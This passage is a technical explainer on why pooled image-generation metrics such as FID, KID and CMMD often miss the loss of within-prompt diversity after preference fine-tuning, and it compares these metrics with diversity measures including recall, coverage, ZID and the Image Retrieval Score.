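| 2.5% | 0.06% | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.003 | 0.05 |

The last column matters because fine-tuning is supposed to change every image, so a small distance from the base model could come from that change or from losing a style. The two effects can also offset each other. If tuning removed the 5% style and also moved every photograph by 0.15 toward where the woodcuts had been, the means would match again and FID would fall from 0.060 to 0.038.

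A pooled test can also fail to detect diversity loss when different prompts lose different styles. In such a test, "woodcuts" in the formula stands for the removed images from all prompts. Suppose tuning removes woodcuts from pictures of foxes and photographs from posters. Together, the removed images may look like an ordinary sample of what remains. The distance between the two groups is then close to zero, and so is the metric, even if ε is large.

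### One fixed image for each prompt

In the extreme case, no metric can detect the loss. Suppose a tuned model returns the same image for a given prompt whatever the seed, and each prompt's image was drawn once at random from the base model's distribution for that prompt, independently of the images for other prompts. Within-prompt diversity is then zero.

Suppose a researcher generates one image for each of 1,000 prompts from each model. Both models supply one random draw per prompt, though the tuned model's draw was made earlier. The two test sets therefore have the same probability distribution, and any number computed from them has the same distribution for both models. This applies to FID, KID, CMMD, coverage, the CLIP score and any future metric, as well as to the judgments of people who look through the whole set with the prompts beside the images.

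If the base model produces a woodcut 5% of the time for every prompt, both sets contain about 50 woodcuts. But anyone who asks the base model for a fox often enough will see a woodcut, while the tuned model always gives a woodcut for 5% of prompts and never does for the other 95%.

Generating a second image per prompt reveals the collapse if the measure compares images for the same prompt. The mean distance between those images falls to zero for the tuned model. Among 1,000 prompts, the base model gives one photograph and one woodcut for about 95 (2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 1,000), and the tuned model does so for none.

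Extra images per prompt help a *pooled* metric much less. Even with unlimited images per prompt, the pooled squared MMD between the two models averages only 1/N of the mean per-prompt value, where N is the number of prompts. This is because each fixed image differs from its prompt's average in its own random direction, and these differences mostly cancel in the pool.

There is less cancellation with few prompts. *TinyGAN* (2020), which compresses a GAN that generates images by class, points out that a model with a single image per class cannot get a good FID, although it can get a perfect Inception Score (an older metric based on a classifier's predictions). With ten classes and thousands of images of each, a collapsed model's pool contains only ten different pictures, so FID will be high.

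DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, made a related argument about FID. FID depends only on the pooled images, so it misses any change in per-condition diversity that leaves the pool unchanged. In their example, one number represents the condition (here, the prompt) and another represents the image. The variance of the image for a given condition drops from 1 to 0.095, but its overall variance stays at 2, so FID is zero. Their example also changes the spread of the conditions, which a fixed list of prompts would not allow. But keeping the variance of the conditions at 4 and raising their covariance with the images from 2 to 2.76 gives the same drop and the same FID of zero.

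As a remedy, DeVries and colleagues propose the Fréchet Joint Distance, which joins each image's vector to its condition's vector and then applies the FID formula. In their example it equals 0.678. It helps when the link between prompts and images has changed, but it can't detect the collapse to one random image per prompt, because both models produce the same distribution of prompt-image pairs.

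Looking at several images together also helps in less extreme cases. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to GAN training by having the discriminator (the network that learns to tell real images from generated ones) judge several images at once. The paper compares two faulty generators that should both produce numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. One never produces anything below 0.2. The other produces numbers in the lower half 40% less often than it should and numbers in the upper half 40% more often. Both are 0.2 from the target in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For groups of four numbers, the distance becomes 0.59 for the first generator and 0.34 for the second. Comparing groups therefore penalizes the complete loss of a region more than a milder imbalance.

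However, comparing groups of images can expose the one-image collapse only if the images in each group share a prompt. When the prompts are unrelated, the images in a group are independent, so if the distributions of single images match exactly, the distributions of groups match too.

Pooled metrics do change when real tuned models lose diversity, because these models do not collapse in the way this argument assumes. They collapse toward high-scoring images instead of random ones. If the reward model gives photographs higher scores, woodcuts disappear from the outputs for nearly every prompt, and their share of the pool falls from 5% to almost nothing. A network also tends to produce similar images for similar prompts. "A fox in the snow" and "a fox in winter" may then get nearly the same picture, which makes the pool less varied.

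DeVries and colleagues tested FID on images of simple synthetic shapes. When they swapped the conditions attached to the images, FID stayed constant because the images were the same. When they reduced the variety of textures that went with each shape, FID rose because the overall mix of images changed too.

A rise in a pooled metric is evidence that the overall distribution of images has changed. It is weak evidence about within-prompt diversity, because a model could produce the same rise by changing the visual style of every image while keeping all its variation across seeds.

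### How much of the variation lies within prompts

For FID, the size of this effect depends on how much of the variation in the pool comes from differences within prompts. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, use the following identity for image classes, and it works for prompts too:

total covariance = average within-prompt covariance + covariance of the prompt means

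To see why, take one feature x with overall mean m and mean m_c for prompt c. The deviation x − m equals (x − m_c) + (m_c − m). Squaring it gives two squared terms and a product term, which averages to zero because x − m_c averages to zero within each prompt.

Suppose that 30% of the total variance lies within prompts, and that tuning halves it without moving the prompt means. The total falls to 70% + 15% = 85% of its old value. If the shrinkage is the same in all directions, the covariance matrix C becomes 0.85C, and the covariance term of FID is

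(1 − √0.85)² · Tr(C) ≈ 0.006 · Tr(C)

That is 0.6% of the total variance, even though half the within-prompt variance is lost. Moving every image in the same direction by 8% of the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the centre would have the same effect on FID. If tuning removed all the within-prompt variance in this way, the term would be only 2.7% of the total variance.

FID is least sensitive to diversity loss when variance shrinks by the same proportion in every direction. Its covariance term is largest when images for one prompt vary only in directions in which the prompt means do not differ. In that case, halving the within-prompt variance gives 0.30 × (1 − √0.5)², or 2.6% of the total variance. Any other arrangement gives between 0.6% and 2.6%, as long as the prompt means do not change.

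FID can completely fail to detect a loss of diversity within prompts if the prompt means move apart. Suppose the covariance of the prompt means grows from 70% to 85% of the original total, while the within-prompt part falls from 30% to 15%. If both parts have the same shape, the total covariance is unchanged and FID is zero. This is plausible in preference fine-tuning because reward models score how well an image fits its prompt, and a model tuned to follow prompts more closely may produce images that differ more between prompts and less within them.

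Losses of diversity on some prompts can also cancel gains on others. Benny and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose points form rings around a shared centre. The rings have radii of 1 and 3 in one distribution, and 1.5 and 2.5 in the other. They report an FID of zero between the two distributions, but they averaged standard deviations when they should have averaged variances. The correct FID is about 0.03. Their point still holds, because changing the last radius from 2.5 to about 2.78 makes the sums of the squared radii equal and the pooled FID zero, even though one class has become more varied and the other less.

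Benny and colleagues propose computing two distances. The between-class FID compares the class means, and the within-class FID compares each class's images with the reference images of that class, then averages over classes. They prove that ordinary FID is never greater than the sum of the two. In the example of halved variance, the between-class FID is zero and the within-class FID is 2.6% of the total variance, about four times the pooled FID under equal shrinkage.

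Similarly, the pooled squared MMD is never greater than the average of the per-prompt values, because pooling lets differences in opposite directions cancel across prompts.

FID needs large samples, but Benny and colleagues had only 50 real images per class for ImageNet. They therefore picked 50 of the 2,048 features at random, computed the distance on those, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. A researcher could do the same for each prompt by generating 50 images from each of the two models. This takes a lot of computation, and it ignores relations between features that are never picked together.

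### Different distributions with the same moments

FID uses only means and covariances, so it is zero whenever these match. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that for every reference distribution with any variation, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. The proof uses a normal distribution or, if the reference is itself normal, a set of separate points placed symmetrically around the mean.

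The second construction is a severe loss of diversity. Suppose images are described by one feature, whose values for the base model follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The tuned model makes only two images, with feature values −1 and +1, equally often. Its feature values also have mean 0 and variance 1, so FID is zero.

KID is also zero, because it uses only moments (averages of products of features) through third order. In this example the third moment, the average of x³, is zero for both models. The fourth moment is 3 for the base model and 1 for the tuned model, but KID doesn't use it.

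The same construction works with all 2,048 Inception features. If the reference features are normal, a model with 4,096 distinct outputs can match every moment through third order. Once the features are transformed to be uncorrelated with variance 1, the outputs sit in opposite pairs, one pair along each axis, √2,048 from the centre. There may be no images with exactly those features, so this shows what the formulas allow but gives little evidence of how often tuned models come close to it.

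Chen shows that actual images can have a low FID without resembling the reference images. Starting from noise, he adjusted 512 images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of an ImageNet sample. The results still looked like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. Their KID was near zero, as it was for the real photographs. Chen optimized the images to match these moments, which preference fine-tuning does not aim to do. If a tuned model has a low FID, it is more likely that its changes are small or offset one another, as in the earlier examples, than that it has matched the moments and changed everything else.

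Raising a polynomial kernel's degree shifts its blind spot to higher moments but does not remove it. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a study of simulated particle showers, notes that a fourth-degree kernel misses any difference beyond the fourth moment. Characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel used in CMMD, have no such limit. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, the Matérn kernel is also characteristic, but the linear kernel is not.

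In practice, what such a kernel can detect depends on its width and the number of images. For the model with two images, the Gaussian kernel gives these values:

| Kernel width σ | True squared MMD | Images per set for three standard deviations above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | about 50 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | about 10,000 |

Tripling the width makes the squared MMD about 600 times smaller but the noise only about three times smaller. Both kernels are characteristic, yet with 1,000 images only the narrower one would reveal that the model makes just two pictures. A kernel can also be too narrow. Bińkowski and colleagues warn that the Gaussian kernel's exponential decay with distance causes serious problems in high dimensions. When σ is far below the typical distance between images, nearly every similarity is close to zero, so the estimate contains little information.

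The formula also shows why MMD with a very wide kernel compares little more than the means. When the squared distance is much smaller than 2σ², the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖² / (2σ²), which is linear in the squared distance. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) shows that MMD with such a linear kernel compares only the means.

This could matter for CMMD, which uses σ = 10. If the CLIP vectors have length 1, as they do when computing cosine similarity, the distance between any two is at most 2. The exponent in the kernel is then at most 4/200 = 0.02 in magnitude, so the straight-line approximation is very good. After the usual multiplication by 1,000, CMMD is roughly ten times the squared distance between the two mean vectors.

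Even so, CMMD would detect some narrowing. For vectors of length 1, the total variance equals 1 minus the squared length of the mean vector, so the mean vector gets longer as the images become more alike. If the total variance falls by 15%, from 0.5 to 0.425, and the mean keeps its direction, CMMD is about 0.03. By comparison, the two versions of Muse that Jayasumana and colleagues tested, one of which they had deliberately made worse, differed by 0.23.

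*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) presents a test based on MMD that can prevent a false alarm. But if the test finds no difference, the sample may just have been too small or the kernel too wide.

### Telling narrowing from widening

FID, KID and CMMD do not change if the two sets of images swap places, so the distance between a base model and a tuned model does not indicate which is less varied. For example, with one feature, equal means and a reference standard deviation of 1, FID is 0.25 whether the generator's standard deviation is 0.5 or 1.5.

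For example, DeVries and colleagues reported nearly equal FIDs for two settings of BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, although one setting produced much more varied images. They changed the truncation value, which scales the input noise and so trades diversity for image quality. At a value of 0.5, FID was 16.5 and the average LPIPS distance between images was 0.380. At 1.5, FID was 16.3 and the LPIPS distance was 0.644. Both FIDs were worse than the 9.6 at the standard setting of 1.0.

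With finite samples, sampling bias can make FID lowest for images with too little variation. Chen took real Inception features and scaled their distances from the mean, using 2,500 images per set. FID was nearly equal when he shrank the distances by 20% and when he stretched them by 10%. It was lowest, by a small margin, when he shrank them by 10%, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

MMD contains the information needed to tell the two directions apart, but the final number discards it. Its formula can be written as

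MMD² = (similarity within the generated set − similarity between sets) + (similarity within the reference set − similarity between sets)

where each similarity is an average over pairs. If the generated images have become more alike, the similarity within their set is higher than within the reference set. If they have become more varied, it is lower. Subtracting one within-set average from the other therefore gives a signed number. The table shows this for a single normally distributed feature and a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

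| Standard deviation of generated images | Squared MMD | Similarity within generated set | Similarity within reference set | Generated minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.816 | 0.577 | +0.239 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 |
| 1.73 | 0.061 | 0.378 | 0.577 | −0.199 |

The first and last rows have the same squared MMD but differences of opposite sign. These differences are also larger in magnitude than the squared MMD. In the first row, the similarity between the sets is 0.667, so the two brackets in the formula are +0.150 and −0.089. Adding them gives an MMD² of only 0.061 because they partly cancel, while subtracting the second from the first gives 0.239. Chen explains that this cancellation can become nearly complete in high dimensions. His diagnostic, ZID, therefore reports a signed measure of spread alongside a score for the overall difference.

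The signed number cannot replace the distance, because it doesn't detect changes that leave the spread the same. If every image moved by the same amount, both within-set averages would stay the same and the difference would be zero. The signed number's sign can also depend on the kernel's width. For Chen's 512 noise images, the medium-width kernel indicated too little spread and the narrow kernel too much, so ZID assigned no direction.

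When outputs from different prompts are pooled, the within-set averages, like other pooled averages, mostly reflect diversity across prompts. Measuring diversity within prompts requires averaging similarity only over pairs that share a prompt. This is equivalent to computing the mean pairwise distance, with distance defined as one minus similarity. Comparing the result with the base model's average shows whether outputs for the same prompt have become more or less alike.

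## Tests in which the loss of diversity is known in advance

A direct way to test a metric is to remove some of the variety from a set of images and see whether the metric changes. Chen did this for FID, KID, ten other existing measures and his own diagnostic, ZID.

These measures use different scales, so Chen turned each one into a yes-or-no test. For most of them, the test pools the two sets of images, splits the pool at random into two new sets of the original sizes, recomputes the metric, and repeats this many times. It reports a difference if the actual split gives a more extreme value than about 95% of the random ones. When both sets come from the same source, the test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a detection rate near 5% means that the metric doesn't help detect that kind of loss.

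### Missing classes and reduced spread

Chen used photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, such as ships and frogs. He reduced their Inception features to 128 dimensions and compared sets of 200 images. In one test he removed two classes from the second set. In another he kept every class but moved each image's features 5% closer to the mean.

| Measure | Detection rate, two classes removed | Detection rate, spread reduced by 5% |
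|---|---|---|
| FID | 93% | 8% |
| KID | 88% | 6% |
| Coverage | 86% | 18% |
| Recall | 10% | 68% |
| Density | 6% | 96% |
| ZID | 85% | 97% |

FID and KID detected the missing classes in about nine trials out of ten but almost never detected the reduced spread. Both metrics respond strongly when the mean of the features moves, which happens when classes are removed but not when the spread is reduced. Density, which is meant to measure realism, detected the reduced spread well because images closer to the mean lie inside more of the reference images' spheres.

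A 5% reduction in spread is a meaningful loss when the images come from many prompts. In the earlier example, where 30% of the variance lay within prompts, tuning would have to remove about a third of that within-prompt variance to reduce the pooled spread by 5%.

The metrics also do not always detect missing classes. When Chen removed 100 of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes, FID detected the loss in 94% of trials, KID in 82%, coverage in 33% and recall in 28%. Losing half the classes was no easier for KID to detect than losing a fifth of them on CIFAR-10. With so many classes in Tiny-ImageNet, the removed ones probably resemble the ones that remain.

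KID needs far more images to detect the loss of a rarer style, because the squared MMD falls with the square of the lost share. To detect the loss of a style that makes up 5% of images as often as it detected the loss of two classes, a fifth of CIFAR-10, KID would need about 3,200 images per set instead of 200. This assumes that the style differs from the other images as much as the two missing classes did.

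More samples help FID detect reduced spread, but they help KID very little. Chen simulated normally distributed data with 100 features. With 100 samples per set, KID detected the reduced spread in fewer than 25% of trials, whether the reduction was 5% or 25%. A 25% reduction in spread removes 44% of the variance. With 1,000 samples per set, FID detected a 5% reduction in 75% of trials, while KID detected it in 8%. One of the Gaussian-kernel tests in Chen's ZID detected the 5% reduction in 99% of trials with only 100 samples.

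With small samples, FID can rank a severe loss of diversity as better than a mild one. Chen compared pairs of sets in which one had lost more of its spread than the other, again with 200 images and 128 features. FID gave the narrower set the worse score in only 27% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. KID did so in 64% of pairs and ZID in 100%. The bias toward too little variation, described earlier, would produce FID's reversed rankings. When Chen instead moved all the images in one direction, FID ordered 98% of the pairs correctly and KID 100%.

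### How ZID works

ZID starts with the average similarity within each of the two sets, the quantities behind the signed number described earlier. It compares each with its average over random splits of the pooled images, then combines them in two ways:

- A weighted sum, which for a Gaussian kernel is proportional to the usual estimate of squared MMD.
- A difference, whose sign indicates which set contains more similar images.

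With a version of ZID that used only the sums, Chen detected reduced spread in 7% of trials and a shift of the mean in 85%. With a version that used only the differences, the rates were 84% and 6%. These results confirm the cancellation described earlier.

ZID computes both combinations for three definitions of similarity. One uses the ranking of each image's nearest neighbours. The other two use Gaussian kernels, one as wide as the median distance between images and the other about a sixth as wide. The overall score depends mainly on the most extreme of the six resulting numbers.

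ZID uses the three differences to label the generated images "under-dispersed" (too alike) or "over-dispersed" (too varied). It applies one of these labels only if the differences are more extreme than in about 95% of random splits and the individually large ones have the same sign.

The narrow kernel is meant to detect images that are unusually close together. In one test, Chen replaced up to half of a set with slightly altered copies of other images in the same set, then restored the original mean and covariance. The result resembles the output of a model that keeps returning nearly the same picture. ZID's score rose with the share of copies, with a correlation between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on how much the copies were altered. The correlations for FID and KID were between −0.13 and 0.06. Restoring the mean and covariance guarantees that FID will miss the change, but random copying would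 barely have changed either one.

Chen's noise images, described earlier, had a better FID than real photographs partly because the samples were small. With only 512 images per set, even two sets of real photographs have a high FID. The noise images scored lower because Chen fitted them to the same photographs that he then used as the reference. When he repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the noise images had an FID of 31.1 and the photographs 76.0. The original noise images had a ZID of 17.2, against 0.86 for the photographs, and no random split of the noise images and the reference produced a score as high. The result shows that comparing raw FID values from small samples can be misleading, but it does not show how diversity disappears in practice, because nobody tunes an image generator this way.

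### Stronger guidance

Classifier-free guidance is a setting on diffusion models that strengthens the effect of the prompt or class label. Raising it makes images more typical of the class and less varied. In its idealized form, guidance of strength w multiplies the probability of an image by

p(class | image)^(w − 1)

where p(class | image) is the probability that the image belongs to the requested class. This is the same formula as the optimum of preference fine-tuning, with log p(class | image) as the reward and β = 1/(w − 1). Actual guidance only approximates this, and its "reward" is how recognizable the class is, not what people like. Even so, it comes closer to preference tuning than deleting classes does.

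Chen tested four guidance strengths on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that generates images by ImageNet class. For each of six classes, he compared 500 generated images with 500 photographs of the same class, so the results describe variety within a class. The table shows the results for one class.

| Guidance | FID | KID | Recall | ZID's signed readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 121.0 | 0.047 | 0.73 | +45 (over-dispersed) |
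| 2 | 76.4 | 0.009 | 0.54 | −6 (under-dispersed) |
| 4 | 92.0 | 0.032 | 0.34 | −72 (under-dispersed) |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.057 | 0.11 | −128 (under-dispersed) |

FID is almost the same at the lowest and highest guidance settings, although recall falls from 0.73 to 0.11. The unguided images are too varied and often unrealistic, while the strongly guided ones are too alike.

FID was lowest at a guidance of 2 in all six classes. At that setting, ZID already indicated under-dispersion in every class, and average recall had fallen from 0.75 to 0.55. Part of the lost variety was bad images, since precision rose in every class. But a developer who chose the setting by FID would still have ended up with images less varied than the photographs.

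SiT-XL/2, a related model, gave similar results. At a guidance of 16, ZID indicated under-dispersion in all six classes, but FID for one of them improved from 125.8 without guidance to 107.2.

FID and KID detect diversity loss much better when the reference set comes from the generator itself. Chen used StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN that generates faces, and reduced the variety of its output by truncation, which pulls every face toward an average one. The reference set was the same model's output without truncation.

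| Truncation value | FID | KID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no truncation) | 5.97 | about 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 6.97 | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 22.1 | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 57.9 | 0.046 | 0.22 |

Both metrics rank all four settings correctly, and the larger losses are obvious. Chen used 5,000 images for FID and 2,500 for KID, and the model makes only faces, so no variation between prompts could hide the loss. But the mild loss at 0.9 raises FID by only one point. Without the value in the first row, a researcher could not tell that 6.97 indicated a loss of diversity.

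When Chen truncated BigGAN and used 450 photographs as the reference, FID first improved from 90.0 to 88.7, then got worse. KID got worse at every step.

### Thinning many styles at once

According to the formula for its optimum, preference tuning reduces the share of every low-scoring style at once, and none has to reach zero. It rarely deletes one style while leaving the others unchanged. Some diversity measures that detect a deleted style do not detect these partial reductions.

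Naeem and colleagues tested both kinds of loss on artificial data with ten clusters of points in 64 dimensions. First they deleted clusters one at a time, and recall and coverage both fell steadily. Then they thinned nine clusters simultaneously by moving their points to the tenth. Coverage fell gradually, but recall did not fall until about 90% of the points were in one cluster. They found the same with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, when they gradually replaced the other digits with zeros.

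Recall fails here because its spheres grow as the generated images become sparser. With k = 3, the sphere around each generated image extends to its third-nearest generated neighbour. If only three images of a style remain, that neighbour must be in another style, so each sphere is large enough to contain most of the nearby reference images. A style that has fallen from 5% to 0.1% of the output can still look fully represented.

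Coverage avoids this problem but still responds slowly at first. For a style that the encoder separates cleanly from the others, the formula that Naeem and colleagues derived gives these values with k = 5 and large samples:

| Share of the style's images that remain | Coverage of the style |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 5% | 22% |

Losing half of a style's images reduces its coverage by only ten points, because one nearby image is enough to cover a reference image.

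*TopP&R* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2023) reports this slow response. In a test on seven artificial clusters, recall did not respond to simultaneous thinning, and coverage fell more slowly than the true diversity. Both measures also performed poorly when nine of the ten classes in a set of ImageNet photographs were thinned.

Another of their tests more closely resembles the loss of minority styles. They built a set from CIFAR-10 with 2,000 images in each of six common classes and 500 in each of four rare ones. They then cut each rare class to 100 images, which removed about 11% of the set. Recall fell from 0.73 to 0.70, and coverage from 0.96 to 0.94. If the encoder had separated the classes cleanly, coverage would have fallen by about 0.05 with k = 5. Images from the common classes probably lay close enough to some rare-class images to cover them.

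TopR, the measure that Kim and colleagues propose, fell by nine points. It estimates how densely images are packed in each part of feature space and ignores those in regions too sparse to distinguish from noise. It then reports the share of the remaining reference images that lie where generated images are also dense enough. This makes it more sensitive to thinning, but the filter discarded 41% of the rare-class images before any thinning. Each of these classes made up about 3.6% of the set, so the filter might discard a much rarer style entirely.

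Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, repeated the cluster tests on six diversity measures, with 1,000 points per set in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. The thinning test was lenient, mainly requiring a measure to fall by at least 0.2 in total and by at least 0.1 when the thinning was 95% complete.

| Measure | Clusters deleted one at a time | Nine clusters thinned together |
|---|---|---|
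| Coverage | Pass | Pass |
| Probabilistic recall | Pass | Pass |
| Recall | Pass | Fail |
| Symmetric recall (the lower of recall and coverage) | Pass | Fail |
| Recall cover | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated β-recall | Fail | Fail |

Probabilistic recall uses the same sphere radius for every generated image, so the spheres in a thinned cluster don't grow relative to the others. Of the two measures that passed both tests, only coverage started close to 1 when the two sets had the same distribution.

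However, coverage failed other tests. In one, the reference set had two separate clusters and the generated set had a single broad cluster that covered both. In another, the two sets differed greatly in one dimension but were identical in many others, which hid the difference when distances were calculated. All six measures failed both tests. The second failure could matter for image models, because a lost style may differ from the remaining images in only a few features.

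Räisä and colleagues consider the objection that artificial clusters are too simple to represent real images, and reply that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a good reason to distrust recall as a test for thinned styles, particularly since recall also failed on photographs and digits. It is a weaker reason to trust coverage, because a measure that passes an easy test may still fail a hard one.

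### Image retrieval as a test of diversity

*Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Image Retrieval Score (IRS), which is based on how many different real images a generator can "retrieve". Each generated image retrieves the real image nearest to it in feature space. If many generated images retrieve the same real image, the generator covers only a small part of the real set.

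Even if 1,000 real images are all equally likely to be the nearest match, 1,000 generated images will retrieve only about 632 of them because some matches will repeat. The method therefore uses the observed count to estimate how many real images the generator would retrieve with unlimited samples. It then divides this estimate by the one for a separate set of real images, which should correct for weaknesses of the encoder.

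The researchers tested IRS by removing classes from a set of real ImageNet photographs. IRS was 100% when all classes were present and fell almost in proportion to the number remaining. Recall never rose above about 0.8. Coverage tracked the loss fairly well but greatly overestimated diversity when few classes remained.

This test deletes whole classes, so it does not show how IRS responds when a class becomes rarer but does not disappear. A calculation suggests that IRS would respond about as well as coverage. Suppose woodcuts fall from 5% to 0.1% of 10,000 generated images, and there are 10,000 reference images, with all those in the same style equally likely to be retrieved. The estimated IRS falls from 100% to about 95%.

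On heart ultrasound videos, IRS showed a much larger loss. Dombrowski and colleagues used 1,277 real test frames to retrieve frames from 7,465 training videos and got 1,159 different ones, which gave an estimated diversity of 86%. With a similar number of synthetic frames, they retrieved only 692, which gave an estimate of 12.3%. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives an adjusted score of 14.3%. The encoder for this test came from a network trained to recognize whether two frames belonged to the same video.

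General-purpose encoders did worse even on real photographs. The researchers compared two sets of real ImageNet images, with twice as many queries as images to retrieve. If every image were equally likely to be the nearest match, the queries would retrieve 86.5% of them. With Inception features and Euclidean distance, they retrieved 60.0%. With CLIP and DINOv2, they retrieved about 67%.

Even a perfect encoder would leave a gap, although Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this one to the encoders. If the features were spread uniformly at random along a single line, the spaces between neighbouring images would vary by chance, so some images would be the nearest match for more queries than others. The expected share would be 75%, not 86.5%.

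A smaller gap also doesn't mean a better encoder. An untrained network retrieved 71.3%, more than Inception, CLIP or DINOv2, but it matched images by their general layout, pairing a dog against a white background with a child on a beach.

The disagreement between encoders is more worrying. At least five of the nine encoders tested gave the same nearest real image for only 3.4% of the ImageNet images. Some disagreement is natural because many photographs have several reasonable matches. Still, any measure that relies on nearest neighbours, including recall and coverage, may depend heavily on the choice of encoder.

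Diversity measures can rank actual generators in opposite orders, although the generators' true diversity is unknown. A version of DiT-XL/2 had a pooled Vendi score of 127, a recall of 0.34 and an IRS of 23%. MAR-H, another ImageNet model, had a lower Vendi score of 81 but a higher recall of 0.72 and a higher IRS of 64%. Strong guidance is one possible explanation, because it can make images of different classes more distinct while making images of the same class more alike. The pooled Vendi score would then rise as within-class diversity fell.

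IRS can also measure a particular kind of diversity for one prompt if the researcher builds a suitable reference set. Dombrowski and colleagues built one by having DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model, generate equal numbers of men and women in various jobs. They then generated images from the same prompts without specifying gender. The score was about 50% for every prompt, as they would expect if one gender were missing. For "human", the model produced only women. A researcher could build a reference set of woodcuts and photographs in the same way, but would have to know in advance which styles to include.

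### How preference tuning differs from these tests

Most of these tests change only one thing, whereas preference tuning can change nearly every image at once. In Chen's guidance experiment, ZID's overall test found a difference between DiT's images and the photographs for every class at every setting, including the best one. A test comparing a tuned model with its base model will probably also find a difference, whether or not diversity has fallen.

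Detection also depends on the size of the loss. FID and KID usually detect the removal of a fifth of the classes or a severe truncation. Given enough images, they should also detect tuning that removes a common style across all prompts. The tests provide much less evidence that FID and KID would detect a small reduction in spread or a decline in a style that was already rare.

None of the tests that pool several classes simulates a model that always gives the same picture for a given prompt while the overall mix of pictures stays the same. The guidance experiments come closest, because Chen compared images within one class at a time. Doing the same for a tuned text-to-image model would require hundreds of images per prompt from both the tuned and base models.

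## Measurements on preference-tuned image models

Unlike the tests described so far, those in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* used preference-tuned models. Liu and colleagues measured the same models with FID and four diversity measures, so their results show how FID behaves when diversity falls.

### FID beside four measures of diversity

They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 common animals and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on longer prompts that combine objects and scenes. They ran each tuning method with PickScore as the reward and again with HPSv2, then tested the older model on 100 prompts and the newer one on 200. The comparison covers these methods:

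- DDPO (older model only) and GRPO use reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. GRPO is the group-based method behind Flow-GRPO.
- GRPO-KL adds a KL penalty with β = 0.001.
- Nabla-GFlowNet aims for the reward-weighted version of the base model's distribution instead of the highest possible reward.
- GARDO and DiverseGRPO change the KL penalty and the weighting of images to protect diversity.
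- DRIFT, the researchers' own method, adds a bonus for an image's DreamSim distance from the other images for its prompt.
- CADS involves no tuning. It makes the base model's images more varied by adding noise to the prompt's representation during generation.

Two of the four diversity measures, DreamSim diversity and CLIP diversity, are the average squared distance between images for the same prompt. The Vendi score must be pooled across prompts, because the base model scored 79 in a smaller test with 40 images for each of 40 prompts, and a set of 40 images cannot score above 40. Recall also appears to be pooled, with the base model's images as the reference set.

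The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward. The reward column is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi | Reward | FID to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.751 | 0.275 | 1.00 | 94.1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| CADS | 0.777 | 0.296 | 0.65 | 97.4 | 0.28 | 8.3 |
| DRIFT | 0.627 | 0.195 | 0.34 | 56.5 | 0.94 | 22.1 |
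| DiverseGRPO | 0.513 | 0.158 | 0.34 | 55.6 | 0.85 | 20.9 |
| GRPO-KL | 0.472 | 0.139 | 0.34 | 55.0 | 0.67 | 18.1 |
| GARDO | 0.467 | 0.145 | 0.26 | 48.8 | 0.82 | 24.1 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.459 | 0.136 | 0.34 | 55.9 | 0.89 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | 0.427 | 0.135 | 0.22 | 47.7 | 0.64 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 0.414 | 0.135 | 0.22 | 43.7 | 0.70 | 23.7 |

Every tuned model lost diversity on all four measures, and every one has a much higher FID than CADS. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the FIDs are much higher. The loss of DreamSim diversity is also larger with HPSv2, but with PickScore it is about the same as on the older model, averaging 35% over the six tuning methods that the researchers used on both:

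| Model | DreamSim diversity (PickScore) | FID (PickScore) | DreamSim diversity (HPSv2) | FID (HPSv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.649 | 0 | 0.649 | 0 |
| CADS | 0.691 | 5.8 | 0.693 | 5.7 |
| DRIFT | 0.459 | 36.3 | 0.440 | 44.5 |
| GARDO | 0.449 | 37.6 | 0.404 | 43.5 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.447 | 31.5 | 0.336 | 60.3 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.433 | 36.5 | 0.406 | 42.3 |
| GRPO-KL | 0.394 | 42.4 | 0.373 | 47.9 |
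| GRPO | 0.361 | 47.3 | 0.348 | 54.7 |

### A severe collapse does raise FID

GRPO with PickScore cut the newer model's DreamSim diversity from 0.649 to 0.361, and FID reached 47. Because average squared distance is proportional to variance, this drop means that tuning removed 44% of the within-prompt variance in DreamSim's feature space. A developer who computed FID against the base model would notice a value of 47.

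The developer could not infer the size of the loss from that value, though, because a given FID does not correspond to a fixed amount of lost diversity. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GRPO removed almost the same share of the variance (45%), but FID was only 24. The two tests used different base models and prompts, and probably different numbers of images. Tuning may also have changed the look of the images more in one test than in the other.

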